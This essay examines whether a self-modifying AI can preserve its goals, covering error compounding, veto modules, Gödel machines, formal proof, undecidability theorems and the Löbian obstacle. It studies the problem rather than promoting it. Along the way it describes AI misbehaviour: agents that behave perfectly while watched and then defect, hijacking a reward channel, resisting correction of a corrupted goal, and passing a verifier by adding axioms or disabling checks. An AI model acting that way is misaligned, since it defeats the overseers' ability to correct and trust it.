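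So n in the formula should count only the changes that can affect the goal or the machinery that protects it. If one change in a thousand can do this, a billion changes include a million risky ones. But a harmless change can become risky if the code is later used for something else. Yudkowsky said he would get nervous if someone took an algorithm for controlling movement and used it to steer the AI's own thinking. A change that was harmless when the algorithm moved an arm could then affect how the AI chose its next rewrite.

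An AI might not rewrite itself often. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is substantially less likely than people usually assume. The way small chances of error add up is itself a reason for an AI to hold back. An AI that cares about its goal and knows that a rewrite might corrupt that goal has the same reason to refuse as Gandhi has to refuse the pill, but this does not restrain an AI that fails to notice the danger.

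Making fewer rewrites doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk, because each one may change more and so be more likely to introduce an error. Ten complete redesigns with a 1 per cent risk each carry a total risk of 9.6 per cent, about the same as a billion small edits with a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ each. The total risk is what matters, and nobody has a good way to estimate it for an AI that doesn't yet exist.

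### Can a corrupted goal be repaired?

Multiplying the chances of survival assumes that a single corruption loses the goal permanently. Another participant in the 2013 discussion thought the argument failed because of this assumption. They wrote that if the first designers miss a problem, the fourth or tenth generation of the design might solve it, and that nobody can simply assume a bug will go undetected through a billion rewrites. They later added that even a crudely built AI might be adequate, correcting its own faults as it became more intelligent and better understood its makers' aims.

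A simple model shows how much this could change. At each rewrite, let a sound goal become corrupt with probability p, and let a corrupt goal become sound again with probability r. If cₜ is the chance that the goal is corrupt after t rewrites, then

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ(1 − r) + (1 − cₜ)p

Starting from a sound goal, this gives

cₙ = [p/(p + r)] × [1 − (1 − p − r)ⁿ]

In the long run, the goal is therefore corrupt p/(p + r) of the time. If corruption and repair are equally likely, that is half the time. If repair is a thousand times likelier than corruption, it is about 0.1 per cent of the time, however many rewrites there are. But if repair is impossible (r = 0), the fraction is p/p = 1, which is Yudkowsky's result.

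So repair can be unlikely, as long as it is much more likely than corruption. But the model doesn't include what the AI does while its goal is corrupt. With p at one in a billion and r at one in a million, the goal is corrupt only 0.1 per cent of the time, but each period of corruption lasts a million rewrites on average. A powerful AI might do something irreversible long before such a period ends.

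Suppose that at each step while its goal is corrupt, the AI has a probability h of doing irreversible harm and a probability r of being repaired. A corruption then leads to harm before repair with probability h/(h + r), so the chance of disaster per rewrite is roughly p × h/(h + r). If repair is 99 times more likely than harm, this chance is a hundredth of p, so a risk of one in a billion falls to one in a hundred billion. Over a billion rewrites, the total risk falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. The risk still compounds, because it is present at every step.

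The harder question is whether r is above zero. Someone in the forum answered that a bug in the code that judges changes might stop the AI from recognising bugs, including that one, and might lead it to add more. A later reply to the idea that a crude AI might correct itself distinguished between becoming an effective agent and keeping a particular goal. Mistakes that make an AI less effective may well get corrected, since a program full of them works badly, but no such pressure pushes the AI towards the goal its makers intended. The AI can learn what that goal was, but learning it as a fact, like the mass of the Moon, doesn't by itself make the AI pursue it.

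Yudkowsky gave the same reason in the October discussion. If a cosmic ray flips a bit and the AI starts to believe that things fall upwards, its predictions will fail, and the undamaged parts of the system can notice. Beliefs can be corrected this way because "reality bites back". But if an error changes a tenth of what the AI values, nothing it observes will show the unaffected parts that anything is wrong. The AI may not welcome outside help either, because it would now have reason to protect the changed goal.

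Steinhardt questioned whether values and beliefs were so different. An AI might have a rule for working out what to value from evidence about people, which he and Yudkowsky called a meta-utility function. Its particular values would then be conclusions from that evidence, and a mistake about them would be like any other mistaken belief. Yudkowsky accepted that such an AI could correct its values, but said that its makers would have to build in this ability explicitly. He expected the rule to be about 10 per cent of the work, and keeping it functioning throughout self-improvement to be the other 90 per cent.

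Steinhardt's proposal makes r greater than zero for the values the AI infers, which is a real gain. But r stays at zero for an error in the rule itself, because the AI would use the damaged rule to interpret the evidence. Wilson had seen a similar limit. He accepted that an AI might fix flaws in its makers' theory of Friendliness, but only if it had an accurate description of what the theory was meant to achieve.

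Redundancy helps against some errors. Steinhardt pointed out that no single place in the brain makes its decisions, and that the rest of the brain keeps working when a part is lost. An AI could likewise keep three copies of its goal and restore any copy that disagreed with the other two. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corruption at each step, two would fail together in only about three of every 10¹⁸ steps. This would protect the AI from cosmic rays, but not from a rewrite that it wrongly judged to be safe and applied to all three copies. Yudkowsky replied to the comparison with brains that people hardly modify themselves, and he put them at about 2 on a scale where a superintelligence scores 10.

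### A veto that stays in place

The makers could try to block bad changes instead of repairing them. In another forum exchange, a critic of MIRI described an AI that controls a robotic arm in a box with ingredients for a cake and a red button that kills a puppy. A "puppy safety module" vetoes any plan that has a non-negligible chance of pressing the button or whose result it can't predict. The critic asked readers to assume that the module's code and hardware have no bugs.

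The cakes are not very good, so the makers let the AI edit a copy of its code and eventually replace itself with the copy. The module must approve this too. In principle, the AI could propose removing the module, but the module would have to agree. The critic asks whether the puppy is now in danger, and whether the module would really refuse to let the AI replace a slow sorting algorithm with a faster one.

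The answer was that the AI would be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because nobody had designed the module for self-modification. To approve a new version of the AI, the module would have to predict everything that version might do, including the further versions it might build. The critic reasonably asked for a better explanation, since a new sorting method need not affect anything else.

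Rejecting only changes with a "non-negligible" chance of killing the puppy can also fail because small risks add up. If the module approves any change with less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing the puppy, a billion approved changes can still make its death almost certain. The module would need to track the total risk it had already accepted, or apply a stricter limit to each successive change.

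*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate, including any such module, can always reach a verdict while accepting every real improvement and rejecting everything else. The proof constructs a program that first runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. But a gate can avoid ever accepting a bad change by refusing some good ones, as the puppy module does. The theorem doesn't show how many good changes such a gate must refuse, and it could easily accept a replacement sorting method.

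Real gates usually run a limited number of tests of limited length. Moser and colleagues showed that such a gate can work perfectly by its own tests while the AI gets steadily worse. They constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. A gate can therefore let through damage at every step, whereas the formula with a small p suggests that errors are rare accidents. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often this would happen to an ordinary AI.

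### Agents that are almost rational

The chance of corruption is an input to both the formula and the repair model. Another approach is to start with an agent that chooses its own modifications and ask which of its imperfections grow. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) showed that an agent with no imperfections can modify itself safely, as long as it judges the consequences of each change by its current goal. Its makers therefore need not punish it for modifying itself, and it remains free to make useful changes, such as a rewrite that gives the same behaviour with less computation.

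In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens when the agent is only nearly perfect. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and a policy for the next step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing what to do, including which policy to adopt after that. The agent receives between 0 and 1 units of value at every step. It discounts the future, so value k steps away counts for only γᵏ as much as value now, where γ is a number below 1. The most value it can expect is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

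The agent's imperfection is that its choices may fall short of the best possible expected total by up to ε. Tětek and colleagues proved that by step t, the value it can expect from then on may have fallen short by as much as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially with t because a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start will therefore tolerate a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. The second term is the most the agent can lose.

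With γ = 0.99, for example, the maximum is 100. If ε is 1, the agent is 99 per cent as good as a perfect one. It can then adopt a series of policies that each take the best action and appoint the next, so that anyone watching sees perfect behaviour up to step 459. From step 460 onwards, every policy takes the worst action for ever. Measured from the first step, this plan falls less than 1 unit short of the maximum, so the agent may choose it.

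Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that always make the best choice by their own standards but have the wrong values, wrong beliefs about the world or too strong a preference for the near future. These agents lose value too, but the loss doesn't grow through self-modification. For instance, if the agent's measure of value is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whether at step 1 or step 1,000. The agent keeps choosing what is best by its slightly inaccurate measure, and it has no reason to adopt a successor with a worse one.

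This fits the distinction between a shared error and a fresh one. A slightly wrong initial goal causes a single loss, whereas carelessness in choosing successors can ruin the agent. The result supports Yudkowsky's view that the danger lies in the process of self-modification, and that a small imperfection there can grow into a total loss.

It does not prove his argument, however, because the loss grows only through discounting and does not depend on repeated bad luck. An agent that discounts more heavily can deteriorate faster, and the loss never exceeds ε by the agent's own discounted measure. The growth matters to makers who care about the distant future but made the agent discount it for convenience, perhaps because planning without a discount would take too much computing.

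The bound is also a worst case. Tětek and colleagues wrote that not every such agent would do so badly, and that errors of random size might need a very different analysis. They assumed that the agent could make any modification at any time and that nobody could correct it from outside. They suspected that the exponential decline would appear in many realistic models without outside correction, but suggested that formal models with it might give more hopeful results.

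## What would a proof guarantee, and what would it leave out?

Each rewrite brings a new chance of error, so even small chances add up over a billion rewrites. Yudkowsky wanted a way to check each change without adding a new chance of error, and he took chip design as his model.

A company can't patch the circuits of a processor it has already sold, so engineers try to prove the design correct first. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky described how they did this for chips with 155 million transistors. An engineer chooses a lemma, or intermediate result, then a complex theorem-prover generates a formal proof of it and a much simpler verifier checks every step. The engineer has to guide the prover because the number of possible proofs grows very rapidly with their length, and relies on the verifier because nobody can read ten billion steps without missing a mistake.

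Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Yudkowsky observed that a formal proof of ten billion steps is therefore as reliable as one of ten steps. If a mathematician working by hand overlooked one bad step in a million, a ten-step proof would have a 99.999 per cent chance of being sound, but a proof of ten billion steps would contain about 10,000 mistakes. Any doubt about a formal proof concerns the axioms, the rules and the verifier, which are the same for every step.

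MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky explained the value of proof. If the axioms are consistent, he wrote, "There are no independent sources of failure." He did not think this made proof certain, since the axioms might contradict one another without anyone knowing. Strictly, the axioms must also be true, because a consistent set can include a false one.

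When a self-modifying AI checks a proof, the physical machine running the verifier can make an error at any step. If it makes one error in 10²⁰ steps, checking ten billion steps carries a risk of one in ten billion, and a second check on a separate machine makes that risk negligible. New axioms are a bigger problem, because proof stops errors from building up only while the AI keeps relying on the same assumptions. An AI that moves to a new kind of chip needs new axioms to describe the chip, and they may be wrong. If it does this a thousand times, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a ruinous mistake each time, the total risk is 9.5 per cent.

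### The Gödel machine

By the time Yudkowsky wrote the chapter, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already designed a program that rewrites itself only by proof. It starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The machine's aim at time t is to maximise

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its surroundings, r is the reward it receives at each moment, and T is the end of its lifetime. E is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

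The machine improves itself like this:

1. The proof searcher writes a small program, which Schmidhuber called *switchprog*, that would change some or all of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running *switchprog* now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.
4. If it doesn't, the search goes on.

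If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later. The proof must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting, which prevents the machine from accepting a small gain that blocks a larger one. Schmidhuber called the resulting changes globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

The axioms have to describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and the surroundings. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the counter that marks a 64-bit processor's next instruction rises by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. In another, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11". The outside world is much harder to describe, so Schmidhuber allowed the axioms to specify a range of possible environments. The theorem is then about average results, and a rewrite can turn out badly even if the proof is correct.

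Nobody has built the machine as specified. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed it among "theoretical toy systems" in 2010. The proof in step 2 has to cover everything the present program might later do, including its later rewrites, and searching for such a proof is extremely slow. Listing all proofs in order of length takes exponential time. Schmidhuber's design instead searches through programs that write proofs, because a short program can produce a long proof. But in the standard form of that search, each extra bit of length halves a program's share of computing time, so a program of 1,000 bits gets about one part in 10³⁰¹. The method is optimal only up to a constant factor, which can be enormous.

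Proof is even harder for programs that learn. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, pointed out that such proofs are hard to obtain when the only evidence about a system is noisy observation, and they used statistical evidence instead. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) observes that existing self-improving programs mostly run their changes and look at the results. Löb's theorem also creates a logical difficulty when a machine tries to prove that a new proof searcher is trustworthy.

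Even a working Gödel machine would not be a Friendly AI. Like AIXI, it might take over its own reward channel, in this case by setting the rewarded input to "11".

### Four gaps

MIRI's 2013 article uses cryptographers' long experience with "provably secure" systems that failed anyway to explain what a proof does not guarantee.

A proof's axioms may be false. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number. Factoring seems to be hard, but nobody has proved it, so his theorem justifies confidence in the system only to the extent that we are confident factoring is hard. A proof about an AI would likewise depend on what its makers assumed about the AI's surroundings.

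A proof may guarantee the wrong property. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that Rabin's system would be much easier to break if an attacker tricked a user into decrypting a chosen message. Rabin's theorem was still true, but his definition of security didn't cover this attack. Similarly, the makers of the AI that fills a galaxy with smiley faces could prove that it keeps its goal every time it rewrites itself, even though the goal is wrong.

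The hardware may not match the model used in the proof. For example, security proofs usually describe an abstract machine that uses no power and gives off no radiation, but attackers can sometimes recover secrets by measuring a real computer's power use or radiation.

Finally, the proof may be wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that such mistakes limit how confident anyone should be in a conclusion that depends on a proof. Machine checking reduces this risk enough to make it the smallest of the four gaps, but it doesn't address the other three.

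Proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail less often than proofs that a code is secure. One forum participant suggested that this is because people can test algorithms and throw out the bad ones before trying to prove anything, and because "correct" is easier to define precisely than "secure". Friendliness looks even harder to test and define than security.

### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky, one of the sceptical visitors of 2013, had made a more sweeping objection in 2012, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, believed the argument was airtight, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on.

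Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, who feared that either the proof or its definition of safety would be wrong. Karnofsky thought even this understated the danger. The makers might formalise their values perfectly and find that those values led to catastrophe. Or the AI might have a mistaken picture of the world that caused no trouble until it had greatly changed its surroundings. More generally, he believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He called the project "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiment to test the theory first.

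Yudkowsky replied that proof was never meant to guarantee safety. He thought an AI was doomed without a proof that self-modification kept its goal stable, and that even with one it only might work. Most of the safety would have to come from proving the right thing. He agreed that a 90 per cent chance of failure would be too low an estimate for a team that simply relied on mathematics for safety, because most goals that look good at first glance would kill everyone. But he argued that human values are not infinitely complicated, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful experts would miss something.

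He added that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. This concedes much of Karnofsky's point, because guessing without a penalty is a form of feedback. Karnofsky's figure is hard to defend, but his reason for worrying is sound. A proof of stability can make that worry more pressing, because if an AI is certain to keep a wrong goal, people can correct the goal only if it already includes letting them correct it.

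None of this is a reason to leave out the proof. Proof and testing can be used together (one participant in the discussion asked who had ever said not to test), and they catch different mistakes. A test can expose a badly chosen goal if it includes a case where the goal leads to bad behaviour, while a proof can rule out a rare error that no practical number of tests would reveal.

MIRI's position was that the AI might work if its makers prove it correct, but that if "we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The second claim is only as strong as the argument about accumulating errors.

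MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because many readers took it as a promise of certainty. The 2013 article initially said that Yudkowsky did not seem to have used it, but a reader later found that he had written of a "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008, so his wording was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. MIRI also did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI. One possibility was an AI with several layers, where only the top layer, which controls the rest, would be simple enough for proof.

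### Programs that nobody can check

Some critics think proof is impossible in principle, and they usually rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it behaves that way.

If a program that never produces an answer counts as unsafe, a perfect safety checker could be used to determine whether any program M stops on any input w. We could build a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like a program known to be safe. The new program is safe if M stops and unsafe if M runs forever, so checking it would show whether M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this in every case, so no algorithm can be a perfect safety checker. If a program that never answers counts as safe instead, the same argument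 works with a known unsafe program in the second part.

Yudkowsky answered that engineers choose designs they can understand and need not judge every possible one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues turned this into a method in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). The method starts with a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property, and ways of combining them that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

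Their main example is an ordinary neural network that passes information forward through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of computation, so the network always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them, but for black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggested a method that needs less computation, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless standard reply. The filtered system is aligned by construction, but only by the second program's criteria, and the main difficulty is writing a program that identifies bad outputs correctly.

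Loops can undo the guarantee. If a program keeps calling the network and acting on its answers, the whole system may never stop, even though each call does. The judge also approves outputs one at a time, so a series of acceptable outputs may still have an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues proposed a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps. This makes the system's behaviour checkable in principle, but not necessarily good. A step limit also fits poorly with an AI that is supposed to improve itself a billion times.

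### The theorems of June 2026

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argued that such escapes fail. The first half of his paper concerns an AI that doesn't change. Rice's theorem applies if the AI's possible inputs are unlimited. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic also leave some true statements unprovable, so an AI can be safe even though no proof of its safety exists.

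An exhaustive search can settle whether one finite machine is safe, but a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can settle whether a safety claim holds for all finite machines. Even for a single machine, the search may take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need more than 10²⁷ years to check them all.

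Gumbau Mezquita concluded that no verifier can have all three of these qualities:

- It never approves an unsafe system.
- It approves every safe system.
- It always finishes in a reasonable time.

A designer can accept a verifier that approves only systems with a short, correct proof of safety. It will reject many safe systems, but nobody has to build those. The designer also doesn't need a verdict on all finite machines, only on the one they are building and the successors it proposes.

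The second half of the paper is about self-modification, which it represents as a rule Φ that turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita assumed that Φ(x) depends only on what program x does, not on its code, that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program which never answers is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. He proved that, under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next step leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether a program keeps its status under Φ depends only on what the program does.

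From this he drew the stronger conclusion that even if people know an AI is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change, unless it has stopped changing what it does. This does not follow, as his own example shows. There, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a version that answers at most the input 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. Anyone who knows that the present program is safe can therefore predict correctly that the next one won't be. The undecidable part was whether the present program was safe.

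The difficulty he described does arise for some kinds of self-modification, but not all. Suppose a program is safe if it answers input 0, and each new version treats input 0 as the old one treated input 1. Knowing that the old program answers input 0 then doesn't help show that the new version is safe, because nobody has a general way to find out whether the old program also answers input 1.

Deductive self-modification doesn't satisfy either of the paper's main assumptions. An AI that keeps its present code unless it can prove the new code safe will never turn a safe program into an unsafe one, provided its axioms are true. It also reasons about how its code is written, so two programs that do the same thing may get different successors. Gumbau Mezquita accepted that restricting the permitted changes can make the theorem inapplicable, but with some loss of the AI's ability to improve.

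He also argued that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor that can fully judge a general AI must be just as general, so it needs its own supervisor, and the regress never ends. A weaker supervisor observes only part of the AI's behaviour, and he constructed programs that behave well in that part and badly elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a proof-checker isn't limited to observing outputs. For example, one line of algebra shows that a program which doubles whole numbers gives an even result for all of its infinitely many possible inputs. The checker can also be far simpler than whatever found the proof, as it was in chip design.

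Gumbau Mezquita discussed an AI that must attach a proof to everything it does. He objected that it could not take safe actions whose proofs were too long, and that it would have to wait for each proof to be checked, because an AI that starts running its new version early acts for a while without a certificate. Both limitations are real. Nobody knows how much improvement an AI would lose by accepting them, and a slow, careful AI may have faster rivals. His theorems rule out a certificate for an AI that is free to change itself in any way, and Yudkowsky wanted to take that freedom away.

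### What proof costs now

In 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could by itself prove a processor design correct within the age of the universe. He hoped that proofs about rewrites would become manageable once an AI could reason at least as well as a human mathematician, but conceded that this might be as hard as building the AI in the first place. A participant in the 2012 discussion expected several generations of AIs that could not improve themselves but were much better than people at finding proofs.

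That is roughly what happened. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best, Bietti and colleagues, 2025) described an AI that proves theorems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. It writes its proofs in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. By late 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major theorems. An AI can now choose the intermediate steps that Yudkowsky's chip engineers had to choose by hand.

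Proofs still depend on their axioms, however easy proofs become. If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, Rabin's theorem would remain valid but would no longer give any reason to trust his encryption system. A proof of an AI's safety could also lose its value without anyone finding a mistake in it.

Proving software correct is closer to what a self-modifying AI would have to do than proving theorems in pure mathematics. Researchers in 2026 were setting AI systems much larger tasks than proving one short function correct. *Vero* (2026) is about whether AI agents can build whole software projects with formal proofs, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) is about whether language models can fix real, reported faults and prove the repairs correct. If AIs become good at this, an AI could prove things about its own rewrites that nobody in 2008 could have proved about a program of that size.

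Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to decide what to prove. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI can prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A specification can also, less obviously, require nothing at all. If it requires good behaviour only for inputs that are both positive and negative, every program satisfies it, because no such inputs exist.

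*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is named after this kind of failure in code written by language models. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets a programmer declare a statement to be an axiom or switch off verification for part of a program. Both options have legitimate uses, but an AI that aimed only to pass the verifier could use them to avoid proving its code correct. A self-modifying AI would need a verifier that did not let it add its own axioms or switch off checks.

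Several other projects deal with turning what people want into a specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) is a test environment for AI agents that turn informal descriptions into formal ones, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits verified code generation in Lean. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls translating what users want into formal terms a "grand challenge" for reliable coding. This is a small version of the translation problem on Yudkowsky's 2005 list, though a programmer who gets a bad sorting program can at least look at the output and try again.

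### Guaranteed safe AI

Yudkowsky wanted proofs only about things an AI controls almost completely, such as its own code running on its own chips. Others have since proposed proofs about its effects on the world. *Provably safe systems* (2023) gives the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Provably safe infrastructure would stop them at every stage. The design program would not produce anything not proved safe for humans, and the DNA machine and the drones would not run without proofs of their own.

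Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, suggested combining proofs with scientific models of the world. He wrote it for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research. In the longer version that ARIA published, he predicts that people will eventually build mathematical models that humans can inspect, covering everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on. He recommends starting now so that the models can serve as a basis for provable safety.

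In 2024, Dalrymple and many co-authors named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on a probability, for example that the chance of serious harm is below one in a million.

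Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is always about symbols. It can show that a program does what a model requires, but not that the model matches the world, and models of living things and societies are rough. In the virus example, engineers know how to approach proving that a DNA machine never runs without a valid certificate, because that is a problem about software. But proving that a molecule is "safe for humans" would take a reliable model of the human body, which biologists do not have.

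Suppose the proof puts the chance of harm at one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some important way. We can then conclude only that the chance of harm is below about 1 per cent. Improving the model could lower that figure much more than improving the proof, which could reduce it by at most one in a million.

Defenders of the approach can fairly answer that a written model is easier to inspect and criticise than one hidden in a trained network, and that a rough guarantee is better than none. Work on the approach continues, and in August 2026 ARIA moved the programme area into a broader one, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Dickson's objection is much weaker against Yudkowsky's original proposal, because a computer chip is one of the few things that people can model almost exactly.

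## Can an agent trust a successor it cannot predict?

In a forum discussion in November 2013, Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, explained why proofs about one program at a time would not be enough for an AI that keeps building its own successor. The millionth version's predecessor would be far more intelligent than the original makers and would design it using principles they don't understand. The makers therefore couldn't check it in detail. They would instead have to argue that the first AI builds only safe AIs, so the second is safe and also builds only safe AIs, and so on along the chain.

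The first AI can't understand the millionth version either, so it needs the same argument when it decides whether to build the second. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to state that argument mathematically in 2013. They called an agent a tiling agent if it approves of successors that share its goals and its way of deciding, because the pattern then repeats like tiles on a floor. They also required the agent to approve a successor without predicting what it will do in each case, which they called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Someone who could predict a stronger chess player's every move would already play as well as that player, so an agent that can foresee all its successor's actions hasn't built anything smarter than itself.

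### The Löbian obstacle

The simplest tiling agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is good. Let T be the agent's axioms and rules of inference, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Let Good(b) mean that action b either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing that matters. The agent takes b only if □Good(b).

Now the agent considers building a successor that uses the same T and the same rule. It can't list the successor's future actions, but it can read the successor's code and prove that

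successor takes b → □Good(b)

To approve the successor, it has to prove that

successor takes b → Good(b)

The missing step is □Good(b) → Good(b), or "if T proves that b is good, then b is good". Anyone who relies on T presumably believes this. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about every theory that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", in symbols L ↔ (□L → φ). Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences.

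1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
3. Putting these together, if T proves L, then T proves φ. This reasoning fits inside T, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □L → φ.
5. But that is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L. With step 4, T proves φ.

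If the agent could prove the missing step for every action, T would prove that every action is good, including harmful ones. For a single action b, the agent can prove the missing step only if it can also prove Good(b). So it would have to do all its successor's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It is a precise form of the problem Yudkowsky noticed in 2004, when he asked how a Gödel machine could replace its own proof-checker.

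Some attempts to get round the obstacle make things worse. For instance, the makers might call an action acceptable if it is good or if T proves that it is acceptable: A(b) ↔ (Good(b) or □A(b)). This definition implies □A(b) → A(b), so by Löb's theorem T proves A(b) for every action. The agent will then do anything, even though the definition seems to require a chain of proofs that ends in real goodness.

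### Weaker successors and strange beliefs

A simpler fix is to give the agent more axioms than its successor. Let T+1 be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can only approve one that uses a still weaker theory. If the first agent starts with a thousand such layers, they run out after a thousand generations. Starting with infinitely many layers doesn't help, because the agent has to give its successor a theory with some finite number of them, and those run out in the same way.

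The successors also lose mathematical ability, which is the opposite of self-improvement. In a puzzle called the hydra game, the player cuts heads off a branching monster, which usually grows new ones, yet the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any one height but not for all heights at once. Adding the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true makes a general proof possible. A successor without that assumption could therefore fail to prove things its parent could.

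Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to stop the loss. One of them uses an endless series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each agent builds a successor that uses the next theory in the series. Every Tₙ contains T together with this assumption:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

ZF is a standard set of axioms for set theory, and any proof can be encoded as a number. An agent can check by calculation whether a given number n encodes a proof of a contradiction from ZF. If ZF is consistent, no number does, so each agent can approve the next one, and no theory in the series is weaker than T. The condition about ZF keeps the series consistent. Without it, T₀ could prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ does, and therefore that everything T₀ proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T₀ could then prove every statement.

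The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. The agent would be convinced that ZF contains a contradiction, although it would never find one. The construction shows that an agent can approve successors as strong as itself, but nobody would want an AI's safety to depend on a belief that is almost certainly false.

Another workaround adds an unknown number κ to the theory. While κ is positive, a proof that an action is safe for κ steps lets the parent conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. An outside observer can take κ to be as large as they like, so the assurance never has to run out. But it isn't clear what κ would stand for in a real agent's beliefs, or why the agent should hold those beliefs.

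Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but real computers have limited memory and time. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so simply limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle.

### Has any real program met the obstacle?

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the sceptics who visited MIRI in October 2013, doubted that any of this mattered in practice. In the forum discussion a few weeks later, he pointed out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem. Programmers also routinely prove facts about complicated software, even though no method works for every program. He thought MIRI should explain why the existing tools for such proofs, or their successors, would not be enough.

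Steinhardt sketched a program that chooses its actions with one piece of code and tries to replace that code with something better. The program could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that might occur. A computer can always check a finite list. If the list includes some moves that can't happen, the program may reject a good replacement but won't accept a bad one. The program can also design the replacement to be easy to check. More generally, he suggested, the makers could require a safety proof with every proposed change.

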